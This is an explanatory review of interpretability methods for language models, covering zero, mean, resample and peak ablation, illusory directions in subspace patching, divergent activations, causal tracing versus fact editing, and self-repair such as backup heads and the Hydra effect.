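The other circuit helps Pythia 2.8B, a language model from 2023, recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the whole model left it with about 33% accuracy, as expected from guessing among three sports. Resample ablation reduced this to 0%, because the replacement values always came from a prompt about a player of a different sport. The model had no information about the right athlete in either case, so the fall from 33% to 0% is a clear case of spoofing. The circuit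 also scored 0% under resample ablation, but this doesn't refute its discoverers' claim, because they wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

The correct circuit depends on the type of ablation, even in a compiled transformer, whose program is known exactly. One of the Tracr transformers computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. The connection from its input to an attention head carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. The circuit therefore needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact. An earlier study had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit and tested three search methods against that circuit. All three used or approximated resample ablation, and none fully recovered the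 circuit. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and scored all three against the circuit required under resample ablation, all three recovered it perfectly.

### Zero against the mean

Researchers who compared zero and mean ablation in different networks reached opposite conclusions. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues studied convolutional networks that sorted small images into ten classes. These networks process images through layers of feature maps, which are grids that record where in the image some pattern occurs. As the researchers ablated more feature maps, setting them to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means, so they used zero in all their other experiments.

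Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, also set activations to zero in fully connected networks, but noted that using the mean was slightly less harmful in a few cases. In GPT-2 small, Li and Janson found that zero ablation caused 44% more loss on average than mean ablation. In LLaMA2-7B, setting the massive activations to zero made the model useless, while setting them to their mean left it unharmed.

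In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared both methods with peak ablation, which sets a neuron to its most common value. They find this value by dividing the neuron's range of activations into narrow bins and taking the middle of the fullest bin. They suppose that a neuron has a default value when the input contains nothing it responds to, and that moving it away from this default adds noise. The table shows the loss (lower is better) after they ablated a random half of the attention neurons (the entries of the heads' outputs before the last matrix) in four transformers.

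| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Best resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B (text) | 2.24 | 2.93 | 3.09 | 3.19 | 4.26 |
| Mistral 7B (text) | 1.89 | 2.35 | 2.43 | 2.49 | 4.52 |
| RoBERTa (filling in missing words) | 3.75 | 5.00 | 5.19 | 5.33 | 7.85 |
| ViT (images) | 0.77 | 2.52 | 2.47 | 2.46 | 3.22 |

Peak ablation did the least damage in the three text models, but the gap between mean and zero ablation was no larger than the variation across random selections of neurons. Resampling did much more damage, but Pochinkov and colleagues drew the values from random characters, random tokens, generated text or random pixels, so this is weak evidence about resampling from ordinary inputs. The ranking also changed with the share of neurons ablated. When they ablated 90% of RoBERTa's attention neurons, resampling from random tokens gave the lowest loss, and peak ablation did worse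 than zero or mean ablation. Not every neuron has a single default value. One neuron in RoBERTa has two peaks, neither at zero, and for the component that outputs 0 or 10 equally often, the choice of peak would be arbitrary.

The difference in neuron type could explain much of the conflict between these results. Morcos and colleagues used ReLU neurons, which often send zero to later layers in normal operation. A neuron that outputs 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest has a mean of 1, which it never outputs. Setting hundreds of such neurons to their means would give later layers weak evidence of every pattern at once, on every image. Attention neurons have no ReLU, and Pochinkov and colleagues found that most of them vary symmetrically around zero, so their means are close to zero.

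The inputs used to compute the mean probably matter as well. Morcos and colleagues averaged over images of all classes, while Li and Janson averaged over prompts for a single task, with a separate mean at most token positions. Li and Janson's means therefore preserved whatever those prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word is a name, whereas zero ablation removed it. This fits the much smaller gap that Pochinkov and colleagues found when they averaged over varied text, although they also ablated a different part of the model. The studies differ in too many ways to separate these explanations. An experiment that independently varied the activation function and the inputs used for the mean would be more informative.

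Training with dropout, which sets random activations to zero, can also make zero a neutral value, because later layers learn to work with missing inputs. But Li and Janson point out that networks trained this way tend to spread each computation over many components, which makes them harder to analyse. Dropout probably doesn't explain the 2018 result, since Morcos and colleagues describe using it only in a different kind of network.

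All these comparisons used models released by 2023, and Guo and colleagues were still testing GPT-2 small in 2026. The differences may not be the same size in current models, especially if they depend on a few very large constants.

### What a report of an ablation must state

Zero and mean ablation test different things, so neither is correct in general. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) explain in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* that zeroing a component deletes its contribution to the residual stream, while mean-ablating it puts a fixed vector in its place. They wanted to extract a small working model from GPT-2 small, and report that deleting everything outside a circuit found by the usual search gives disastrous results. One would expect this if the search looked only for information that distinguishes the prompts.

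Miller and colleagues advise researchers to decide first which task they expect the circuit to perform. They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes GPT-2 output a name at all, and mean ablation if the aim is only to explain which name it outputs. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used exactly the same method, so scores from different papers can rarely be compared directly.

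A reader needs to know the replacement value, the reference distribution and how many inputs the researcher drew from it. Small samples can be misleading even when the method is sound. For example, only the longest prompts reach the last token positions, so a separate mean for each of those positions would average few prompts and could reveal which ones. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling the late positions. For optimal ablation, the reader also needs to know which loss the constants minimise and whether the researcher tested them on new prompts.

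The report should state whether the researcher ablated components or connections, at which token positions, and whether these were inside or outside the circuit. It should name any part left untouched, such as the first token, and say whether the run began from a clean or a corrupted prompt. It should also define the measure, including the order of averaging, and give the spread of results across prompts.

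The term "mean ablation" therefore doesn't fully describe how Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87%. They also ablated the circuit's own heads at token positions outside the circuit, computed each mean from only about seven sentences, and divided one average logit difference by another.

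## Interventions that create effects the network does not normally have

An intervention can change the output even if the network doesn't normally use what the researcher altered. Spoofing by a replacement value can cause such false positives. Searching for something to alter can also cause them, because an algorithm that looks for a large effect may find one that never occurs in normal operation.

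### Patching along a single direction

Networks often represent a feature as a direction in activation space rather than in a neuron of its own. Researchers test such a direction by subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along it. If a(A) and a(B) are a component's activations on prompts A and B, and v is a vector of length 1, patching from A into B gives

a(B) + [v·a(A) − v·a(B)] v

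The parts of the activation at right angles to v keep their values from B. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from 2023, uses gradient descent to adjust v until the patched network behaves as if the feature had changed.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a direction can pass this test even though the network doesn't use it. Such a direction combines a disconnected direction, which varies with the feature but doesn't affect later layers, with a dormant one, which would affect later layers if it changed but hardly varies between inputs. Patching has an effect only when the two are combined.

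Suppose a component has two neurons, d and m. Neuron d outputs +1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, and no later layer reads it. Neuron m outputs 0 on both prompts, and later layers add 6m to the logit difference. The rest of the network contributes +3 on A and −3 on B. Patching from A into B gives the following results.

| What the researcher patches | Resulting (d, m) | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
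| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −3 |
| d alone | (+1, 0) | −3 |
| m alone | (−1, 0) | −3 |
| Both neurons | (+1, 0) | −3 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | +3 |
| The direction (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −9 |

Along (1, 1)/√2, the activation is about +0.71 on A and −0.71 on B. This difference comes entirely from d, but the patch changes d and m equally. The logit difference becomes +3, its value on A, so the patch appears to succeed completely. But the patched activation, (0, 1), occurs on neither prompt, and replacing the entire component has no effect.

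If v makes an angle θ with the d axis, the patch moves m to sin 2θ, which is largest at 45°. A search for the direction with the largest effect would therefore find the equal mixture.

### The experiments on GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small as it completed sentences that name two people. According to Wang and colleagues' circuit, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two names came first, and heads in layers 9 and 10 use this signal to find the right name. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. A false positive could easily arise there because the MLP's 3,072 neurons feed an output of only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from the output.

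Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name order in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. A fall of 100% in the logit difference means the model no longer favours either name on average. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means only that three of the heads that copy the name cannot read that part when forming their queries.

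| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, while the residual stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect. The test sentences used new names, objects and templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect does not require the MLP to have learned anything about names.

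They found the same pattern when they used DAS to make GPT-2 XL give one landmark's location for another. Patching along the learned directions often changed the answer, but patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect, and so did patching along those directions with their disconnected part removed.

### The reply, and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) first object to the test itself. They apply it to a toy network that Makelov and colleagues used as an illustration. The network copies a number x to its output through three hidden neurons with values x, 0 and x, which the output weights by 0, 2 and 1. The first neuron is disconnected, the second is dormant and the third carries the signal. Patching the third neuron's value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 changes the output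 from 1 to 5. But part of this neuron's direction is also disconnected, because a change of −1 in the second neuron and +2 in the third cancels out at the output. Without that part, the patch gives only 1.8, so the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct fails the test.

The figure of 1.8 depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, would widen the gap. In this example, however, both the correct direction and the illusory mixture of the first two neurons give 5 after rescaling, because only one direction in this hidden layer affects the output. Without rescaling, the illusory mixture gives 2.6, which is better than the correct direction's 1.8, so the test fails to identify the correct direction either way. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in the toy network are artificial,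 since rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also think that the evidence from real models is weak. GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of the sentences right, but the direction flips only 4.2% of predictions, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half when the probability of the right name drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues answer this kind of objection in their original paper by arguing that several components often share a signal, and that three that each halved the logit difference would together reverse the prediction. Wu and colleagues also criticise the factual experiment because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may work for no other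 pair.

Both groups agree on much of what happens in GPT-2 small. Wu and colleagues' own search found a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that flipped about 70% of predictions, and one in the MLP that flipped about 4%. The groups disagree about whether an effect that relies on disconnected variation should be called an illusion. Wu and colleagues regard it as a fact about how the network represents information across many neurons. The patch is good evidence that changing this direction changes the answer, but the result of patching the whole MLP counts heavily against the claim that the MLP normally passes later layers information about which name came first.

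Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer an explanation that doesn't require a dormant pathway. They prove that the effects of patching the orthogonal parts that make up an activation add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts have an opposing effect. In the two-neuron example, the two diagonal directions have effects of +6 and −6, which add up to the whole component's effect of 0.

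The usual DAS objective always rewards a larger effect, so it selects directions whose effect exceeds that of replacing the whole input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, a learned direction for the sentiment of a film review changed the output three times as much as replacing the entire review did. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, penalising any departure from the effect of replacing the whole input, and most of the excess disappeared for directions just before the output in fourteen models. By their standard, even the residual stream direction in GPT-2 small has a somewhat inflated effect, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole stream.

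But changing one part can also have a larger effect than changing the whole even when the network normally uses that part. In the worked example with components P, Q and R, noising P lowered the logit difference by 10, while corrupting all three lowered it by only 5, because R normally opposes P. A larger effect from the part is therefore a reason to investigate what counteracts it, and does not prove that the network never uses the direction.

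### Activations that never occur naturally

The patched activation (0, 1) in the two-neuron example is an extreme case of a common problem. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call an activation divergent if it lies outside the range that natural inputs produce. Even patching a single neuron can cause this. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues also measured divergence for DAS, sparse autoencoders and mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two classes' average activations. All three moved activations further from the natural distribution than ordinary variation would.

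Divergence is harmless to a claim about the network's behaviour if it does not change what later layers compute. For example, if later layers use only the sign of some value, an unnaturally large value does no harm. Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In their example, the outputs of three ReLU neurons add up to a score, and a positive score means class A.

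| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input plus mean difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input plus mean difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the mean difference changes the network's answer for both B inputs to A, as intended. But for the first input, this works only because the intervention activates neuron 3, which no natural input does. The intervention can also have harmful effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of this network, a context signal of 0.9 doesn't change the answer for any natural input, but after the intervention it switches the answer to a third class.

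Whether a divergence from the network's normal behavior is harmful depends on the claim being tested. If later layers cancel out a change, it doesn't undermine a claim about the final answer, but it can invalidate a claim about the neurons between the intervention and the output.

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to DAS training. For each patched activation, they average natural activations that have the feature values the patch should produce, and penalise the distance from this average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, using the penalty alone cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions worked better on classes outside the training set. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty reduces all divergence, harmless or not,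 and may not remove every hidden pathway.

Later work suggests that distance from natural activations is a poor sign that an intervention relies on a pathway the network does not normally use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. They scored each measure by how often it ranked a successful intervention that needed a planted pathway above one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task with gendered pronouns and never above 0.62 on any task. Interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway often produced activations closer to natural ones than interventions that succeeded without one.

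Their own test instead limits each neuron in later layers to the range of values it takes in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. The score was at least 0.82 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

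Liu and Chen also give the best evidence so far on how common the problem is in unmodified models. In GPT-2 small and the two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one kind of DAS on a grammar task. They had barred this version from using the directions that carry the genuine signal, so the figure shows what a search can find without those directions rather than how often ordinary searches go wrong. The low figures for the other models don't rule out interventions in which each neuron's value is normal but the combination is not.

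### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Researchers also check where a model stores a fact by editing the weights there. ROME changes a fact by adding a matrix abᵀ to the output matrix W of one MLP, so that the MLP's output on an activation x gains the vector (b·x)a. ROME computes a and b so that, for example, the model answers "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. The 2022 paper that introduced ROME used causal tracing to choose the layer. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, editing should work best there.

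In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing results barely predict which layer is best to edit. They point out that a successful edit at the location tracing suggests does not show that editing works in proportion to the strength of the tracing result, or that no other location would work as well.

Makelov and colleagues argue that an edit, like a patch, can create a pathway. Replacing x with x − (v·x)v has the same effect on the MLP's output as changing W to W − Wvvᵀ, an edit of the same form as ROME's. For many ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, they found a v that came close to reproducing the edit. They scored each intervention by the fraction of the possible rise in the new answer's probability that it achieved. When they removed the disconnected part of v, every score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore work by connecting a direction the MLP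 previously ignored to one that later layers respond to, whether or not that MLP stored the fact. This explains why editing succeeds in so many layers, but it doesn't show that causal tracing finds the right one.

Other researchers blame the tracing. According to *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), tracing concentrates on the subject and neglects the rest of the fact, so edits also change things they should leave alone. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. Li and Janson's results with an optimised constant showed that the choice of corruption also matters.

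*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models that learn to fill in masked words, and found better agreement between tracing and editing: both pointed to the early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject. This may be compatible with the results of *KnowledgeDebugger*, which also found that tracing tended to converge on one region. Tracing may identify a broad region correctly but be unreliable for choosing the single layer to edit.

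### Carrying content and being needed

Recalling a fact may also involve several kinds of information in different places. Guo and colleagues' comparison of swapping with zeroing helps separate these kinds. They interpret greater harm from swapping as a sign that the component carries content for the task, and greater harm from zeroing as a sign that the computation needs the component whatever it carries.

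At the last token of prompts that ask for a fact, replacing the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP with its output from another prompt had 2.31 times the effect of zeroing it, as measured by the researchers' index. In one case, they ran "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with this MLP's output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", and the right answer, "Yahoo", fell from first to 95th place. Two other standard measures ranked this MLP even lower than zero ablation did, at 11th and 13th of the model's 24 attention layers and MLPs (12 of each). For the late MLPs, the two interventions had similar effects, or zeroing did more harm.

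A large swapping effect could also be spoofing. To reduce this risk, Guo and colleagues took each replacement from one of the ten prompts most similar in difficulty and in how much each layer contributed to the answer. The index also stayed below 1, the level they treat as a warning, throughout the factual task. Neither the matching nor the low index ensures that the swapped value combines naturally with the rest of the network.

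Guo and colleagues then tested how the effect reached the output. After swapping the first MLP, they reset the late attention layers and MLPs at that position to their original outputs, which removed 82% of the squared change in the logit difference. Most of the effect therefore depended on how later layers processed the swapped value, rather than on a direct route through the residual stream. But the test doesn't show that those layers processed the value in their usual way. Guo and colleagues also limit their labels to the task and prompts they used, so a component that carries content in one task may only support the computation in another.

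### Checks and their blind spots

Several checks lower the risk of a false positive, but each has a blind spot.

| Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Patch the whole component as well | Genuine mechanisms inside the component that cancel each other |
| Remove the disconnected part of the direction | Hidden pathways where no part is clearly disconnected, as in most of the residual stream |
| Patch the residual stream instead of an MLP | Hidden pathways in later layers |
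| Test on new prompts | Illusory directions that generalise |
| Measure the distance from natural activations | Hidden pathways that respond to nearly natural activations |
| Limit later neurons to their natural ranges | Unnatural combinations of normal values |

Another approach is to choose directions that vary independently, so that recombining their values should still give a natural activation. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) argues that this avoids the illusion. In the two-neuron example, it would do so by ruling out the two diagonals, because the values along them are identical on each prompt and therefore not independent. But a direction can vary independently even if later layers don't use it, so the useless neuron d would still meet the criterion.

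Random directions are a useful control for claims about what a network uses. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), a simple classifier could read distance information from a few dimensions of a transformer's activations. Removing those dimensions had almost no effect, while removing the same number of random dimensions substantially reduced accuracy, which indicated that the information was present but unused. The same control would not expose an illusory direction, because such a direction has a much larger effect than a random one.

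Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, including that a patch activates no dormant pathway. They also ask researchers to test at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. None of the ten interpretability papers they read had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. They chose the papers deliberately, so the count doesn't estimate how common the omission is.

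## How language models respond to losing a component

If components downstream of an ablated one change their output and partly offset its removal, the ablation understates what the removed component did. Researchers call this compensation self-repair, whatever mechanism produces it.

### Backup and negative heads in GPT-2 small

The first known case comes from the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the right name, a task that Wang and colleagues call indirect object identification (IOI). When they ablated the three name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, other heads that do not normally copy the name on this task began to do so. Wang and colleagues called these heads backup name movers, and noted that the circuit a researcher finds depends on which components have already been removed.

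Two more heads, in layers 10 and 11, make the right answer less likely. They attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Passing a name through their weights and reversing the sign put that name among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong. When the name movers are ablated, the backup heads raise the right name's logit more and the negative heads lower it less.

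*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much backup heads compensate when the name movers are ablated. On the paper's prompts, the logit difference between the two names was 2.57, and ablating all three name movers lowered it only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

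Wang and colleagues saw something similar in the MLPs, which they did not otherwise study. GPT-2 small still did the task well after losing any one MLP other than the first, but failed after losing all the later ones at once. This may be ordinary redundancy rather than self-repair, because nobody showed that the remaining MLPs changed their contributions.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was the layer's direct effect, meaning what its output adds to the logit of the model's most likely next token. The second was how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer, using replacement values from 15 other prompts.

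McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, ablating a layer had a smaller effect on the output than the layer's direct contribution, even though ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it. The ablation effect and the direct contribution were also poorly correlated except in the late layers.

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" ablated one layer and measured the direct effect of every other layer before and after. In its examples, ablating attention layer 18 left most later attention layers almost unchanged, but the contribution of layer 20 grew substantially. The paper names this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, though it acknowledges that the comparison is loose because the compensation is usually partial. Several later MLPs had been lowering the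 logit of the top-ranked token, and they lowered it less once the attention layer stopped raising it.

McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, which rules out one obvious explanation for the compensation. The measurements don't show how complete the compensation is. Layer 20 replaced some of layer 18's effect on the output, but layer 18 may also have supplied information to other layers. McGrath and colleagues say that only ablating several layers at once could show whether layer 20 replaced that information too.

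### Copy suppression and erasure neurons

If the MLPs respond to what earlier layers write, that would explain their weaker opposition. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) had found an attention head in GPT-2 small that behaves this way, suppressing the token that the model is currently predicting. If a researcher ablates an earlier head that promotes "Mary", the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the suppressing head has less to suppress. The head follows the same rule before and after the ablation, and its weaker suppression explains part of the self-repair in the IOI circuit.

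A later component can cancel part of what an earlier one adds to a logit. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this erasure, and they call its disappearance after an ablation anti-erasure. If the later component cancels 70% of the earlier one's contribution, ablating the earlier one also ends the cancellation, so the logit falls by only 30% of the direct effect. The other 70% counts as self-repair.

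Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Earlier work had used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues had ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in Pythia-1B on ordinary text, using a million tokens of the model's training data. They repeated the measurement in several other models. For many heads in the later layers, the model partly compensated for the ablation.

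To look for erasure in individual neurons, researchers ablated an attention head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M and examined the neurons in that MLP. For each token where the MLP compensated most for the lost head, they picked the neuron that contributed most to this repair. That neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, even though the MLP as a whole nearly always raised it.

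A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In LLaMA-7B, whose MLPs have 11,008 neurons each, the top neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differ from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the layer change by small amounts that mostly cancel out, so adding up only the largest contributions can give more than 100% of the total.

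### Repair by normalisation

Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair where no later component could have caused it. In the Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer read the same stream in parallel, so nothing but the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. This step divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its size. If an ablation changes the factor to S′, the right token's logit changes by

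Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. A head that raises the right token's logit tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. S′ is then less than S, and everything left in the stream counts for more. Suppose that the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The formula gives 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor hides more than half of the head's contribution.

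Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The final LayerNorm's divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect had increased it.

Across models, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise estimate. Self-repair as a share of the direct effect can take extreme values, so they capped it between 0 and 100% on each token before averaging. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation factor at its original value during an ablation.

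### How noisy repair is, and why it might exist

Averages hide large differences in self-repair between tokens. A model may compensate almost fully for losing a head on one token and hardly at all on the next, and on some tokens it does better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects that were not clearly related to the damage from ablating it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation or follow simple rules.

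They do not think self-repair ruins the search for circuits, which only has to sort components into important and unimportant ones. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they should still stand out even when repair reduces their measured effect. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified, especially if some are repaired more than others. If a head has a large direct effect but its loss is perfectly repaired, one could call it either irrelevant or important but replaceable, and the measurements fit both descriptions.

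Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis as a possible explanation for self-repair. On this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a guess at the final answer, and each layer updates it to bring it closer to that answer. Several heads could then be capable of the same task. The first of these heads would perform the task and add a signal that it is done. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal is missing, and a later head would perform the task instead.

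Some of their evidence supports this hypothesis. On general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names with nothing ablated, so they do not act only after an ablation. They also start copying names on the IOI task if a researcher gives them the residual stream that the name movers read. And some heads do less when their own output is added to their input, as they would if that output indicated that their task was already done. But Rushing and Nanda had the impression that models do not compensate for the loss of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Circuits like the one for IOI, whose heads depend on one another in a fixed order, also fit the hypothesis badly.

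### Finding backups by removing what they replace

Single ablations miss a backup that does nothing in the intact model, and Gong and colleagues prove that other measurements on the intact model can miss it too. In their example, the logits are

z = z₀ + [q + (1 − q)a] w

where q is 1 if the primary component is present and 0 if it is absent, a is the backup's activation, which is normally 1, and w is the logit change that both can supply. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever a is. Ablating the backup has no effect, and the gradient with respect to a is zero. An irrelevant component that is also active at 1 has the same activation, the same gradient and the same ablation effect, so no score based on these can tell the two apart. Once the primary is gone, ablating the backup removes w, while ablating the irrelevant component still does nothing.

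Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures each component's effect twice, first in the intact model and then with a chosen primary set S removed:

score(u) = E(effect of ablating u after S) − E(effect of ablating u alone)

E measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of that change across the vocabulary, weighting each token by the probability the intact model gives it. A component that has the same effect in both conditions scores zero, however large that effect is. The change in a component's effect includes its interactions with every subset of S, and the method measures their total without testing each subset separately.

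Gong and colleagues tested the method on the IOI circuit. They removed the three name movers and ranked GPT-2 small's other 141 heads, eight of which earlier researchers had documented as backups. A method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen head that isn't one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| State of the model | What ranks the heads | Score |
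|---|---|---|
| Intact | Effect of ablating the head | 0.603 |
| Intact | Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| Intact | Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.581 |
| Intact | AtP*, a corrected form of attribution patching | 0.665 |
| Name movers removed | Gradient | 0.767 |
| Name movers removed | Effect of ablating the head | 0.758 |
| Both | Growth in the effect of ablating the head | 0.941 |

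Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two states. Replacing the weighted variance with a plain squared distance between logits still gave 0.905, and applying a gradient method in both states gave 0.938. On one graphics processor, the method takes about six seconds for GPT-2 small and about six minutes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

The score is high partly because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by ablating the name movers. A similar procedure, ranking heads by the growth in their direct effect on the two names, scored 0.971. Conditional co-ablation can be used without knowing which logits matter, but it relies on the same kind of evidence as the labels.

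Two controls support the result. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets instead gave an average score of only 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. The second control held the normalisation factors fixed, which raised the score from 0.941 to 0.983. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the growth of the other heads disappeared on average. Normalisation therefore explains little of the backups' response in this circuit, though its role may differ elsewhere.

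A head may also respond to an ablation without affecting the result. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not compensate. Holding the eight documented backups this way lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Holding the method's own top eight lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random result varied widely.

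Gong and colleagues then applied Wang and colleagues' completeness test by ablating the name movers in both the whole model and the circuit alone. The gap below is the difference between the two resulting drops in logit difference.

| Circuit | Gap |
|---|---|
| Circuit without backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads added | 0.50 |
| Documented circuit, including its backups | 0.30 |
| With the top eight by growth added | 0.24 |
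| With the top eight by effect after removal added | 0.18 |

Ranking heads by their effect after the removal gave a smaller gap than ranking them by growth. Gong and colleagues argue that ranking by effect picks heads with large effects of any kind, and that the gap alone cannot identify the backups. They therefore removed each set of eight together with the name movers and compared the result with removing the documented backups. The heads ranked by growth came closer, with a KL divergence of 0.17 between the two sets of predictions, against 0.46 for the heads ranked by effect. But their logit differences were still 0.99 away from those of the documented removal, which is large relative to the intact value of 2.57, and random heads were only slightly further off at 1.24. The method finds heads that compensate, but its top eight are not interchangeable with the documented eight.

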